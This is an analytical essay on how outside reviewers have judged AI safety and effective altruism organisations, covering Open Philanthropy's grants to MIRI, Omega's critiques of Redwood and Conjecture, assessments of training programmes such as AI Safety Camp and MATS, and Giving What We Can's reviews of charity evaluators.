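In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million, or $1.25 million a year. The annual amount was close to what it had refused in 2016, and the grant came sooner than planned. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), the main reason for the grant was that an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in AI safety had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a big one would look like a special endorsement.

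Only the first reason was evidence of MIRI's quality, since the second was about Open Philanthropy's other grants. That evidence came from one person. If any given expert has a 5% chance of being very impressed by a mediocre paper, a funder who asks ten experts has a 40% chance of finding at least one who is. Open Philanthropy did not say how many experts it had asked about this result, and it kept the reviewer's name and reasoning private. When a reader asked for the criteria behind the grant, Open Philanthropy said it did not have permission to share them.

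Still, one strong supporter can matter a great deal for hits-based research. Open Philanthropy and its advisers overall remained sceptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy now had a much better case that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That view is compatible with thinking that the work will probably come to nothing.

The new grant also settled a bet. In October 2016 a long-standing critic of MIRI had bet Carl Shulman, another member of the movement, $1,000 at even odds over whether Open Philanthropy's next review would be more favourable, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. Shulman won and gave it to MIRI. The critic took the result as a sign that MIRI was doing better than he had thought. That was reasonable, but the bet was about Open Philanthropy's opinion, so Shulman could have won even if logical induction never makes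 an AI system safer.

### Later grants and a failed programme

Open Philanthropy made two more grants for MIRI's general support, in 2019 and 2020, but published no new technical review for either. The 2019 grant totalled about $2.65 million after an addition that November (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019). For both this grant and the $7.7 million grant in 2020, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amounts by combining its members' judgements. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) had mentioned a condition that, if the grant grew, Open Philanthropy should not provide more than half of MIRI's funding. MIRI (2020) reported that Open Philanthropy was by then covering about 60% of MIRI's predicted budget for two years.

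By then most of MIRI's research was private, so outsiders could not examine it as the reviewers had in 2016. Open Philanthropy had written in 2016 that, after two years, it would probably want a case for the research that was stronger and easier to evaluate, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. The committee may have known more than it published, but a donor reading the later pages could not tell whether MIRI had met any of these conditions.

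Eight months after announcing the largest grant, MIRI gave up on the private programme that Soares said had "largely failed". He explained in *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

MIRI started the failed programme in 2017, and it was different from the work reviewed in 2016, so its failure doesn't prove the reviewers right. Some of the older kind of work had continued, and the public research that MIRI found most interesting in 2020 came from Scott Garrabrant, and from Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. Garrabrant was the lead author of two of the papers the reviewers had found unexciting, and Kosoy had written the one that divided them. This doesn't prove the reviewers wrong, because MIRI was judging its own people.

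In 2023 MIRI changed direction again. Its top priority is now to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understand it much better and can keep it secure. It also explains its views to a wide audience and continues some technical research. A donor can learn almost nothing about how good MIRI is at this work from the 2016 verdict on five mathematical results. Open Philanthropy's worry about undiplomatic communication matters more now than it did then, but the evidence for it is ten years old and partly about people who may have left.

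### Were the reviewers right?

The finding that MIRI had made limited progress was probably a little too harsh. The reviewers had good reasons for most of their comments on the individual papers, and Soares agreed with much of what they wrote. But MIRI had not yet written up its strongest result, so no outsider could read it, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it would remain very uncertain about the result until MIRI did so. Waiting a few months for the paper might have led to a more favourable review and perhaps a larger first grant.

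Later events have mostly supported the advisers' view on relevance. Deep learning has driven nearly all the progress in AI since 2016, with only half of their 20 years gone. This is the situation they warned about, and in 2017 MIRI itself came to expect advanced AI sooner. No AI developer is publicly known to have made a system safer with logical induction. However, the advisers' claim that a theory of good reasoning is useless to people building deep learning systems was an opinion, which the speed of deep learning does not prove, and most of them worked on machine learning themselves. The theory could still help someone later, or influence researchers in ways nobody has traced.

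Open Philanthropy also judged MIRI's agenda less promising than other research it might support, but it did not describe putting that other research through the same process. One of its advisers rated Fallenstein and Kumar's paper about as promising as other safety proposals the adviser had seen. If the reviewers had also read five results from a rival group, without knowing which group had produced each result, donors would have had a much better idea of whether MIRI's work was unusually weak or typical of early AI safety research.

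## What have other outside reviews of AI safety groups found?

MIRI gave Open Philanthropy papers, plans and many hours of conversation because it wanted a grant. Most other reviewers of AI safety groups had no money to offer. They relied on what the groups had published and what people were willing to tell them, and they often worked in their spare time.

Five of these efforts show how much outsiders can find out. Every year from 2016 to 2021, Larks, an Effective Altruism Forum user, compared each group's research with its budget. NunoSempere's *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021) assessed 12 organisations that hoped to improve the long-term future. In 2023, two anonymous critics calling themselves Omega wrote about the research groups Redwood Research and Conjecture. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* examines a training programme whose organisers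 commissioned the assessment. In 2026, a professional evaluator new to AI safety checked how 17 training programmes measured their own results.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer could see | How the reviewer judged |
|---|---|---|
| Larks | Published research, plus budgets and reserves where groups shared them | Read the year's papers and compared them with spending |
| NunoSempere | Websites, annual reports and colleagues' opinions | Listed the questions an estimate would have to answer, then gave tentative answers |
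| Omega | The public record and confidential conversations | Compared output with funding and with other groups' best work |
| Arb Research | A survey and the publication records of 101 participants | Estimated how many people became researchers because of the camp |
| The 2026 evaluator | The programmes' published claims | Checked the claims against five standards of evidence |

### Judging research from the outside

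Larks wanted to do for donors roughly what a stock analyst does for investors. Each review described and criticised individual papers, then compared each group's output with its budget. Larks also checked budgets against savings to see which groups needed money soon. In 2021, for example, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group, had about $3.5 million in cash, which it expected to last two or three years.

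A careful outside reader can find weaknesses this way. One researcher described scenarios in which competition between AI companies ends in human extinction. Larks objected that competition fierce enough to make companies maximally efficient is normally very good for their customers and leaves the companies no money to fortify themselves. The objection is basic economics, but colleagues who had all read the same AI literature might not have thought of it.

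The comparison with budgets worked less well. Oxford had banned the Future of Humanity Institute from fundraising that year, so the Institute could not share its finances and Larks had to guess them. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published so much that Larks could cover only a selection, which made the Center look less productive than it was. Larks also had so many conflicts of interest by then, some of them secret, that the review warned readers to assume one with every group, so readers could not tell which judgements to discount.

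NunoSempere had hoped to produce numerical estimates like GiveWell's, though far more uncertain. To rank the 12 organisations, he would have had to put numbers on everything he was unsure of and convert each organisation's work into a common unit. He did not get that far, and warned readers not to base real decisions on the results. To support the warning, he cited errors in his earlier reviews. By his count, a review of 24 grants contained two significant mistakes and about six minor ones, and a review of ten prize-winning forum posts contained significant errors about at least three of them. He may have missed other errors, but few reviewers publish such figures, and they can help donors decide how much to rely on the next review.

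His estimate for LessWrong, a website where much AI safety research first appears, depends heavily on the choice of unit. He assumed that 100 votes on a post represented two weeks of a researcher's work. Posts received about 40,000 votes in 2020, which he converted into about 17 years of research. The site had a staff of about six. If 100 votes represented two days' work, the total would be about three years, less than the staff could have done themselves. He also did not know how many of the posts would have appeared elsewhere without LessWrong.

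People who knew the organisations soon corrected some of NunoSempere's details. He had written that the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to grow food after a catastrophe, had not answered his questions about its budget and staff. The Alliance could not find the questions, and he concluded that he had probably confused its web address with another. He had thought the Future of Humanity Institute's biosecurity team surprisingly small, until a contractor for the team explained that its web page left out students, fellows and recent recruits. He had also thought that the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, had few links to neighbouring groups, but a former fellow there listed half a dozen people who had moved between them. Reviewers from a neighbouring group would probably have known all this before they started.

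The Alliance also disputed his arithmetic. Its own model gave a 95% chance that extra money would do more good at the Alliance than in AI safety, whereas his inputs gave about 50%. David Denkenberger replied for the Alliance with an example in which nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening and would destroy 10% of humanity's long-term potential, and preparation would prevent half of that loss. Preparation would then be worth 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.50, or half a percentage point of humanity's potential. After realising that he had misread part of the model, NunoSempere tripled one of his figures, but he still thought the Alliance's figures were too high.

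He judged some research mainly by whether it matched his own priorities. After skimming the work of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he classed about five of its researchers as aligned, four as uncertain, and 14 as unaligned or unproductive. Readers of a draft called this "almost unfairly subjective". When he found a group too large or unfamiliar to assess, he tended to rely on its status or on other reviewers. He cited Larks's favourable opinion of some of the Future of Humanity Institute's work, and he gave weight to Open Philanthropy's continued funding of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. A donor who treated his view and theirs as separate endorsements would therefore count some opinions twice.

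### When should a research group have results?

One of the two people behind Omega had more than four years' experience in technical AI safety research, and the other had no technical background. They chose to review groups that had received more than $10 million a year and little outside evaluation. Omega thought newcomers were choosing employers by their prominence because they never heard the criticisms that experienced people made in private.

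Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, had received about $21 million since it started in 2021, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy. Omega thought Redwood had too few experienced machine learning researchers, had grown too fast, and had produced little for the money. Omega's main example was a project to train a language model never to write a passage in which someone got hurt. The model still failed on randomly chosen prompts, which Omega called unsurprising because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade failing to solve similar problems.

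Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped to review MIRI in 2016, was an adviser on some of this work. He replied that a critic could say the same of any ambitious project that failed, and that people had advised him against many of his own most successful ones. But he agreed that Redwood had been slow. He said it had taken several months to find out that its later approaches were not working, when one or two might have been enough, and had spent a few weeks stuck on a problem that turned out to be a standard one in another form. Omega then said they did not object to the choice of problem. The exchange turned a complaint that Redwood could do little about into advice to check the literature and stop sooner. Omega could not have known about the wasted weeks, but a reviewer who had worked on similar problems could have found out by asking.

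Omega's second review was of Conjecture, a London company that started in late 2021 and raised about $10 million from investors. Omega thought that all of Conjecture's public research put together would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, and advised most people to work elsewhere. Marius, a researcher, objected that Conjecture was doing hits-based research. Conjecture tried an idea for about two weeks, published the results with a warning that they were preliminary, and moved on if they weren't promising enough. Marius thought reviewers should mainly judge how well Conjecture was searching for promising ideas.

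Another researcher, Rohin, asked how funders were supposed to choose between groups on that basis, since anyone can claim to be doing hits-based research. He wanted Conjecture's defenders to give specific reasons for expecting a hit. Marius then gave some, including research on "sparse coding" that had led several independent researchers to change what they worked on.

Omega expected a group to have a hit by the time it had spent $10 million. At a generous $300,000 per person per year, that pays for 33 person-years of work, which they thought was more than enough to try a variety of approaches. A group with no hit by then had either expanded around an unproven idea or tried several ideas that all failed, and Omega would count either as strong evidence against the group. They also expected good researchers' failures to teach other people something.

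This is a reasonable way to set a limit, but the evidence is weaker than Omega suggested. Suppose each project takes three person-years and a good group succeeds with one project in ten. In 33 person-years, the group could finish 11 projects and would have a 31% chance (0.9^11) of failing at all of them. A poor group that succeeds with one project in fifty would have an 80% chance. A donor who initially thought the group equally likely to be good or poor would, after 11 failures, still give it a 28% chance of being good.

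The calculation is also based on the money Conjecture had received rather than the work it had done, which is what a reviewer needs to count. Conjecture was about 18 months old and had grown from four people to at least 22, about a third of whom worked on products. It had almost certainly done much less than 33 person-years of research.

The comparison between Redwood and the Center for Human-Compatible AI has a similar flaw. Omega wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times the Center's funding but not 3.5 times its output. The funding figure seems to include the third of Redwood's money that was spent on running a shared office for other organisations. Without that third, Redwood had a little over twice the Center's funding. Omega acknowledged that the two had similar numbers of people working on catastrophic risks.

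In light of later events, both groups look better than Omega judged them to be. Conjecture's sparse coding work used sparse autoencoders, tools that break down the activity inside an AI model into parts that people can interpret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind later ran large projects with such tools, although researchers at DeepMind eventually found them less useful than they had hoped. Conjecture was not the only group pursuing this approach, and the lead author had already left, but the work was closer to a success than Omega's verdict suggests. The independent researchers who changed direction had recognised its value early.

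Later in 2023, Redwood turned to AI control, which means finding ways to use an AI model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Other groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute, have since taken up the subject. This success supports Steinhardt's plea for patience with ambitious research. But Redwood had already cut its research staff from about 15 to 10 by then, so its success with AI control does not show that Omega was wrong about the earlier growth.

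### Evidence that readers could not check

Omega also relied on private conversations, in which current and former staff described burnout at Redwood, trial periods of up to four months, and dismissals with little warning. Redwood saw a draft, and Omega reported that Redwood was already changing who managed its researchers and introducing two months' notice or feedback before dismissing people. These changes began before publication, so they cannot be credited to the critique. Redwood's chief executive publicly called growing too fast its most important mistake. He said that two people at Open Philanthropy had warned him about this several times, and that the rapid growth had contributed to bad experiences for some staff.

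Readers corrected Omega too. One pointed out that Redwood was not the best-funded nonprofit laboratory Open Philanthropy had supported, because OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it received $30 million. Omega amended the passage and kept a public log of changes.

Conjecture was much less receptive. It accepted that its research output had been weak, as it had already said publicly, but called the post a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It complained that Omega had ignored its new research direction and drawn on confidential discussions with funders in 2022. Omega replied that Conjecture had published little about the new direction, and that over 90% of the post came from public information and Omega's own impressions. Omega did remove some details and soften the tone.

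Omega's most serious allegation was that Conjecture had expressed more interest in products to investors than to people in effective altruism. Omega could not name their sources, and Marius had heard from current and former staff that the company was open with investors about its concern for safety. Readers had no way to decide between these accounts. A panel that both sides trusted could at least have interviewed both sets of witnesses and reported how far their stories agreed.

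*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* accepted that anonymity can be useful for whistleblowing, but argued that people have a right to face their accuser and warned that anonymous accusations are open to abuse. Omega had said that signing the critiques would be professionally unwise. Working as volunteers, they spent at least 50 hours on the Redwood critique and many weekends on the one about Conjecture. They planned to write about Anthropic next, but in *Omega's Shortform* they announced a short break and described how hard one of them had found the hostile comments. No critique of Anthropic seems to have followed.

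### Do training programmes produce researchers?

A reviewer can often see whether someone who took a course now works on AI safety, but it is difficult to tell whether the course was the reason.

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into teams that do a short research project with a mentor. Arb Research tracked 101 participants from three online camps and found 21 who first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Arb then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9% of participants) who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

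Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps. Only 24 of the 249 replied, and four of them said the camp had been pivotal. That is 17% of those who replied, but only 1.6% of all participants if the camp was not pivotal for anyone who did not reply. Arb estimated, with 70% confidence, that the share was 5–10%.

Arb calculated the cost per new researcher by dividing the camp's proposed annual budget of $60,000 to $300,000 by the number of researchers the camp would produce from 100 participants. The table also shows the cost using the 1.6% figure, which Arb did not include in its calculations.

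| Annual budget | If 1.6% become researchers | If 5% do | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $37,500 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $187,500 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Arb's summary gives the middle two of its four estimates, $12,000 and $30,000. For comparison, one fund was paying about $53,000 a year for a person to retrain in AI safety. The camp therefore looks cheap on most of Arb's assumptions, but not on the most cautious ones. Arb also acknowledged that it could not judge the quality of the new researchers' work, and that people who apply to such camps are already interested in the field and might have entered it anyway.

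Sam Holton, who led the study, had expected to find hardly any clear cases of the camp changing someone's career, but found several. Holton investigated independently, but two of Arb's directors had attended the camp and could comment on a draft. One of them, Gavin Leech, appears in the report as a typical researcher produced by the camp. Arb disclosed these ties, but an assessor with no alumni on its staff would have been more convincing.

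The evaluator who examined 17 programmes in 2026 found that only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. None of the 17 had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, or decided how to measure success before a course began. One had published the full cost of each success. Two gave response rates for the surveys behind their claims, and two printed caveats beside their main figure. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and had raised $35 million, said that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such a role or say how many graduates it had counted.

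A high employment rate may mostly show that a programme picks good people. MATS, a selective programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, found that 30% of its alumni would have taken part without being paid. People that keen might well have found another way into the field. Even when someone owes their job to a programme, the field gains little if the employer would otherwise have hired somebody just as good. None of the 17 had published anything on whom employers would otherwise have hired.

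Different programmes can also claim the same success. MATS quotes a founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, saying that Apollo would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp's organisers list two Apollo founders among their alumni. Both programmes may have been essential, but a donor who adds up the successes each one claims will count Apollo twice. A reviewer looking at one programme at a time would easily miss this double counting.

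### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

The 2026 evaluator proposed an inexpensive remedy. Most of these programmes score their applicants and reject the majority, so they could compare the later careers of applicants who were narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected, a method called regression discontinuity. Applicants with nearly equal scores are probably about equally able, and a large difference between the two groups would therefore suggest that the programme had helped.

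Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100. Eighteen months later, 75% of its alumni work full time on AI safety, and it advertises this figure. Of the 40 people who scored 70 to 72, 24 (60%) work in the field. Of the 40 who scored 67 to 69 and were turned away, 16 (40%) do. The programme seems to have raised the chances of applicants near the cutoff by 20 percentage points, a much smaller effect than the 75% figure might suggest.

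The first group was slightly better, which could explain part of the gap. If each extra point on the application goes with a rise of two percentage points in the chance of working in the field, the three-point difference in average scores explains 6 of the 20 percentage points and leaves 14. Chance is a bigger problem, because with only 40 people on each side the margin of error is about 21 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. Ten programmes that pooled their data might have 400 people on each side and a margin of about 7 percentage points, but they would learn only their average effect, not which of them was best.

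Another objection, from someone who had worked with ML4Good, which runs short training camps, was that the comparison leaves out the best participants. He said a camp exists mainly for the best three of its 15 or so participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. The evaluator replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible, but a cutoff study cannot test it. The study would help a funder decide whether a programme should admit 70 people instead of 60, but not whether it should exist.

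Rejected applicants may also join a rival programme. If many of those who narrowly miss MATS do so, the study would measure how much better MATS is than the alternative. Donors would find this useful as long as they did not mistake it for the benefit of MATS over no training.

Another reader worried that a programme could run the study privately and publish it only if the result was good. The evaluator recommended publishing the definitions and planned analysis beforehand, and having the applicants' careers recorded by someone who does not know who was accepted. Programmes would also need a lawful basis for using old applications, such as the applicants' consent.

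### Evaluations that only the funder has read

Ryan Kidd of MATS thought the evaluator had misread the lack of published evidence. He said that AI Safety Camp had paid for an assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had no strong reason to do so. Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in great detail several times without publishing the results, and he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees.

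He also argued that these might be better than independent reviews. Few people can evaluate AI safety work, and Coefficient Giving employs many of them. Grantmakers in the field were finding it hard to hire more. A reviewer who knew only statistics could count jobs and papers but might not know which research was useful. Experts still disagree, for instance, about whether training AI models on human feedback, a standard method, has made the world safer or more dangerous.

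Other readers answered that choosing the best available grant differs from measuring what a programme achieved, and that people who understand AI safety are not necessarily good at measuring results. They also said that programmes, applicants and other donors could learn from published evaluations and find mistakes in them. One wanted Coefficient Giving to publish at least its rough calculations for grants above $10 million. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be best, and said he would pay for one himself if MATS did not have an obvious conflict of interest.

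Other donors cannot treat the existence of these investigations as evidence that MATS works. Kidd did not say what the investigations found, and a funder can renew a grant for reasons that have little to do with results, as Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI showed. Coefficient Giving may still have good reasons for its confidence in MATS.

The shortage of experts matters less for some questions than for others. Only someone who knows the field can judge whether an alumnus's research is good, and a neighbouring group might be well placed to help. But no such knowledge is needed to find out where 400 applicants now work, or to notice that a programme hasn't said how many people answered its survey. Staff at any of the 17 programmes could have pointed this out about the others, but nearly all of them worked the same way and may have thought it normal. The person who did point it out came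 from a profession that routinely uses comparison groups.

ML4Good, which was not one of the 17, responded by publishing an assessment it had used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and the full cost of each success. ML4Good said it would try to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

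## Which groups in the field have already reviewed one another?

Few groups in effective altruism or AI safety have reviewed one another. Giving What We Can has examined charity evaluators and grantmakers since 2023, but they do not examine it in return. GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, a smaller research group, have each found faults in the other's work but have not agreed on a scheme for mutual review. The clearest two-way example in AI was in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, though neither reviewed how the other was run.

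### How Giving What We Can reviews evaluators

Giving What We Can recommends charities and funds to donors. It has too few researchers to assess charities itself, so it relies on evaluators and grantmakers. Until 2023 it chose them partly by reputation. For example, it gave its top rating to StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression in Africa, after a recommendation from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving.

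Since then it has also examined the evaluators. Its researchers ask for documents, then list the cruxes they will use to decide whether to rely on the evaluator. One crux for a fund that supports animal charities was whether its scoring of applications tracked marginal cost-effectiveness, meaning how much good the next dollar would do. The evaluator comments on the cruxes before the main investigation, and its comments have sometimes changed them. The researchers also share their thinking with the evaluator throughout, so that the verdict does not surprise it.

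By 2024 outside experts were commenting too. Whitfield (2024), in *Evaluating Evaluators 2024*, reviewed a grant programme run by Animal Charity Evaluators and shared the preliminary conclusions with the programme's staff to check whether the review had missed or misread anything. Six other people commented on the cruxes or the findings, including one from the rival fund that the programme had to match, which could offer criticisms but had no vote. Whitfield warned that a report built around cruxes dwells on a programme's weakest points and does not give a balanced picture.

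Giving What We Can has been open about the project's limits. The most awkward conflict of interest concerned Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and ran a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, such as those from AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, disclosed that Giving What We Can had started this fund in 2022, asked Longview to manage it, and written its launch announcement. Giving What We Can and Longview were also projects of the same legal entity. Giving What We Can gave up its role in publicising the fund partway through the review, and then recommended the fund.

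Some reviewers were given more access than others. Longview showed Townsend the reasoning behind some of its grants, with sensitive details removed, but only one case in which it had thoroughly considered a grant and not made it. A reviewer who sees mainly approved grants cannot tell how well a grantmaker turns down bad ideas. Animal Charity Evaluators shared much more in 2024, providing 287 of that year's 324 applications along with its reviewers' scores and comments. It left out only the applications it had no permission to share.

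The researchers also knew little about animal welfare or catastrophic risks, and spent only about ten working days on each review in the first two rounds. They concentrated on how evaluators made decisions, which takes less specialist knowledge to assess than the grants themselves, so the reviews are better evidence of whether a fund's procedure is sound than of how much good its money does.

### What the reviews decided

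Over three rounds, Giving What We Can reached the following decisions.

| Evaluator or fund | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | Relied on | – | Relied on |
| Happier Lives Institute | Review stopped early | – | Not yet relied on |
| Founders Pledge's global health fund | – | Not recommended | – |
| Animal Welfare Fund | Recommended | – | – |
| Animal Charity Evaluators' list of charities | Not relied on | Not relied on | – |
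| Animal Charity Evaluators' Movement Grants | Not recommended | Recommended | – |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Recommended | – | – |
| Longview's fund | Recommended | – | – |

The meaning of a recommendation varies by field, because Giving What We Can's researchers compare each evaluator with the best alternatives they know. In global health they compare it with GiveWell, which has a large staff and long experience. Founders Pledge's fund failed that comparison. *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* reports that some of the fund's cost-effectiveness estimates contained errors and poorly justified guesses, and that the senior researcher who managed the fund had recently left.

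The standard was easier to meet in catastrophic risks. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many grants to AI safety researchers, passed in 2023. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* criticised the fund's slow replies to applicants and thin records of why it had made grants. But Giving What We Can thought the fund had good applicants and a good basic process for choosing between them, and knew of no clearly better place to give. It could not justify ranking this fund above or below Longview's, so it split the money in its own catastrophic risk fund equally between them. A donor can read both verdicts as "probably as good as anything else available", a weaker endorsement than GiveWell received.

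The 2025 review of the Happier Lives Institute shows what a reviewer without much knowledge of the subject can find just by reading two of a group's reports carefully. The Institute compares charities by how much they raise people's ratings of their own wellbeing. It evaluated the Against Malaria Foundation, one of GiveWell's top charities, in 2022 and a malnutrition charity in 2024, using different assumptions. When Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* put the newer assumptions into the older calculation, the malaria charity came out roughly level with the Institute's own top recommendations, though the new figure was highly uncertain.

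The Institute replied to *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (Giving What We Can, 2025) and agreed that it should remove the inconsistency. It did not accept that malaria prevention improves wellbeing so much, because few studies have measured this effect directly. Both sides called the review constructive, and Giving What We Can described the decision as unusually difficult.

### A programme that changed

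The best evidence that these reviews improve anything comes from Movement Grants, a programme run by Animal Charity Evaluators. It funds mostly small projects in places or for species that other donors neglect. In 2023 Giving What We Can thought the programme gave too much weight to countries with few animal advocates and spread its money too thinly, but a year later Whitfield found large changes.

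| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 200 | 324 |
| Share of applications funded | about 25% | about 10% |
| Share of successful applicants who got all they asked for | about 10% | about 70% |
| Share of money spent in sub-Saharan Africa | 33% | 8% |
| Limit on a single grant | $50,000 | None |

Whitfield also checked how much a country's neglect could still help an application. Neglect counted for 13% of one score, which counted for 25% of the total, so its weight was about 3%. The reviewers also did not follow the totals strictly. Whitfield read the reasoning behind three grants to neglected countries and found it convincing enough. Giving What We Can recommended the programme and promised it half of the money in its animal welfare fund.

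Animal Charity Evaluators (2024) confirmed that it had made several adjustments after reflecting on the first review. Both sides therefore agree that the review had some effect, which is rare in this field. The review was probably not the only cause of the adjustments, because Animal Charity Evaluators (2023) had replied to it that much of the feedback matched weaknesses it had already identified, including the question of whether to make fewer and larger grants.

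It is less certain that the changes were improvements, and nobody has measured whether the 2024 grants helped more animals than the 2023 grants. In that same reply, Animal Charity Evaluators defended its support for regional projects in countries with few advocates, because it thought they would help the movement in the long run. Giving What We Can accepted that reasonable people might agree with this. Yet within a year sub-Saharan Africa's share of the money had fallen by three-quarters. The programme's manager told Whitfield that the programme had favoured places with too little room for the movement to grow, so the staff may have changed their minds. But they also knew that a better verdict could bring in money, and a reviewer who controls funds cannot easily tell whether a group has been persuaded or is just complying.

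Animal Charity Evaluators could also show the result to its donors. Its *2024 ACE Year In Review* (2024) described the result as "external validation" of its grantmaking. The peer review's findings supported a narrower conclusion, that the programme was about as good a place to give as the Animal Welfare Fund had been a year earlier.

### What the reviewed groups disputed

Much of the disagreement was about evidence the reviewers had not seen. In 2023 Giving What We Can decided not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' list of 11 charities, but asked it for more material on three of them, of its choice. Animal Charity Evaluators wanted to make the case for more than three, and found the deadlines hard to meet because they fell at its busiest time of year.

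Giving What We Can then recommended one charity from the list, The Humane League, for its campaigns to persuade companies to treat chickens better. It relied on four pieces of evidence from other organisations and did not investigate the campaigns itself. James, a reader of the announcement, doubted that many experienced animal advocates would choose this charity as the best use of extra money, and suspected a preference for work that is easy to measure. A member of the research team conceded some bias of this kind, saying that The Humane League had won partly because good public evidence about it already existed, and that some of the others might have been just as good or better. Giving What We Can dropped the recommendation in 2024 because the evidence was out of date, and stressed that it did not think worse of the charity's work.

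A year later, Animal Charity Evaluators made almost the opposite complaint. It suspected that its detailed public reviews had counted against it, because Giving What We Can judged the reasoning in them and gave too little weight to reasoning that Animal Charity Evaluators had not published. If so, a group could get a better review by publishing less. Reviewers can avoid rewarding secrecy by asking every group for the same internal records and treating a refusal as a finding.

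Founders Pledge's research director called the review of its global health fund thorough and useful, but objected to the standard and doubted that any organisation except GiveWell could meet it. The fund makes quick grants of $50,000 to $200,000 to young charities, some of which GiveWell has since supported. Founders Pledge would rather accept more errors than spend weeks on one small grant and miss the next promising charity.

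Another reader pointed out a problem with tolerating errors. Suppose 100 projects all have a true score of 10, and a hurried evaluator's estimates are typically 3 points too high or too low. The 16 highest estimates will average about 14.5, so an evaluator that funds those projects will have picked the ones it overrated most. The research director agreed that uncertainty inflates the estimates for funded projects, all else being equal. The fund may still do a lot of good, but a donor should be wary of its claim that its grants do at least ten times as much good as giving cash to poor people. Founders Pledge received this useful criticism from a stranger because the review and its reply were public.

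### No new verdict on AI safety funders

In a July memo, *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) listed five programmes that Giving What We Can relied on, including the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's fund, and said that Giving What We Can planned to review evaluators in catastrophic risks that year. Both funds are now closing. The Long-Term Future Fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new team and a somewhat different remit, so Giving What We Can does not think the 2023 verdict applies to it.

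The planned 2026 round shrank to a single review. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that the researchers approached eight possible evaluators in catastrophic risks, and only one, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready. They hoped to have results by December. They expect to do several more reviews in early 2027, including one of the Transformative AI Fund, which will have made some grants to examine by then.

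Donors who care about AI therefore have no current review from this project to rely on. They also have few evaluators to choose from. Moore counted only nine organisations in the movement that serve the public and have at least three full-time staff working on evaluation or grantmaking. Moore knew of no evaluator other than Founders Pledge looking for the best giving opportunities in AI risk, although several grantmakers work in the area.

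### The Happier Lives Institute and GiveWell

The Happier Lives Institute has also reviewed reports by Founders Pledge, but its exchanges with GiveWell have had more visible effects. In 2022 it examined GiveWell's case for deworming, or giving children cheap pills against parasitic worms. GiveWell had assumed that treatment would raise children's later earnings by the same percentage throughout their working lives. The Institute pointed out that the gains in the main long-term study seemed to shrink over time. GiveWell accepted the criticism, estimated that accounting for the decline could make deworming 10–30% less cost-effective, and launched a contest for more critiques of its work.

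The following year the Institute was itself reviewed. It had recommended StrongMinds, which runs group therapy in Uganda and Zambia, and compared it with giving poor households the same amount in cash. The comparison changed several times.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Good done per dollar, compared with cash |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Happier Lives Institute | about 9 times |
| Early 2023 | Happier Lives Institute, after a critique | about 7.5 times |
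| March 2023 | GiveWell | about 2.3 times |
| November 2023 | Happier Lives Institute | about 3.7 times |
| November 2024 | Happier Lives Institute | about 5.3 times |

The first revision followed a critique by James Snowden, a former GiveWell researcher then at Open Philanthropy. The Institute had estimated that when someone recovers from depression, each other member of the household gains 53% as much as the patient. Snowden argued that the few studies behind this figure did not support it, partly because family members in some of them had received treatment directly. The Institute cut the figure to 38%.

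GiveWell made larger reductions. It expected families to benefit even less, and therapy to work less well in an ordinary programme than in a trial. It also allowed for patients telling interviewers what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear. The Institute disputed several of these adjustments, then reworked its analysis with a much larger set of trials. Its new estimate was much closer to GiveWell's than to its own original one, but rose again a year later as the Institute gathered more evidence.

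The critics were therefore right that the first estimate was too high, at least by the Institute's later estimate. The exchange could not settle whether donors should fund StrongMinds, because that also depends on how to weigh improving people's happiness against extending their lives. GiveWell judged StrongMinds about a quarter as cost-effective as the programmes it was funding, many of which save children's lives. Someone who puts more weight on relieving misery could accept most of GiveWell's corrections and still prefer StrongMinds.

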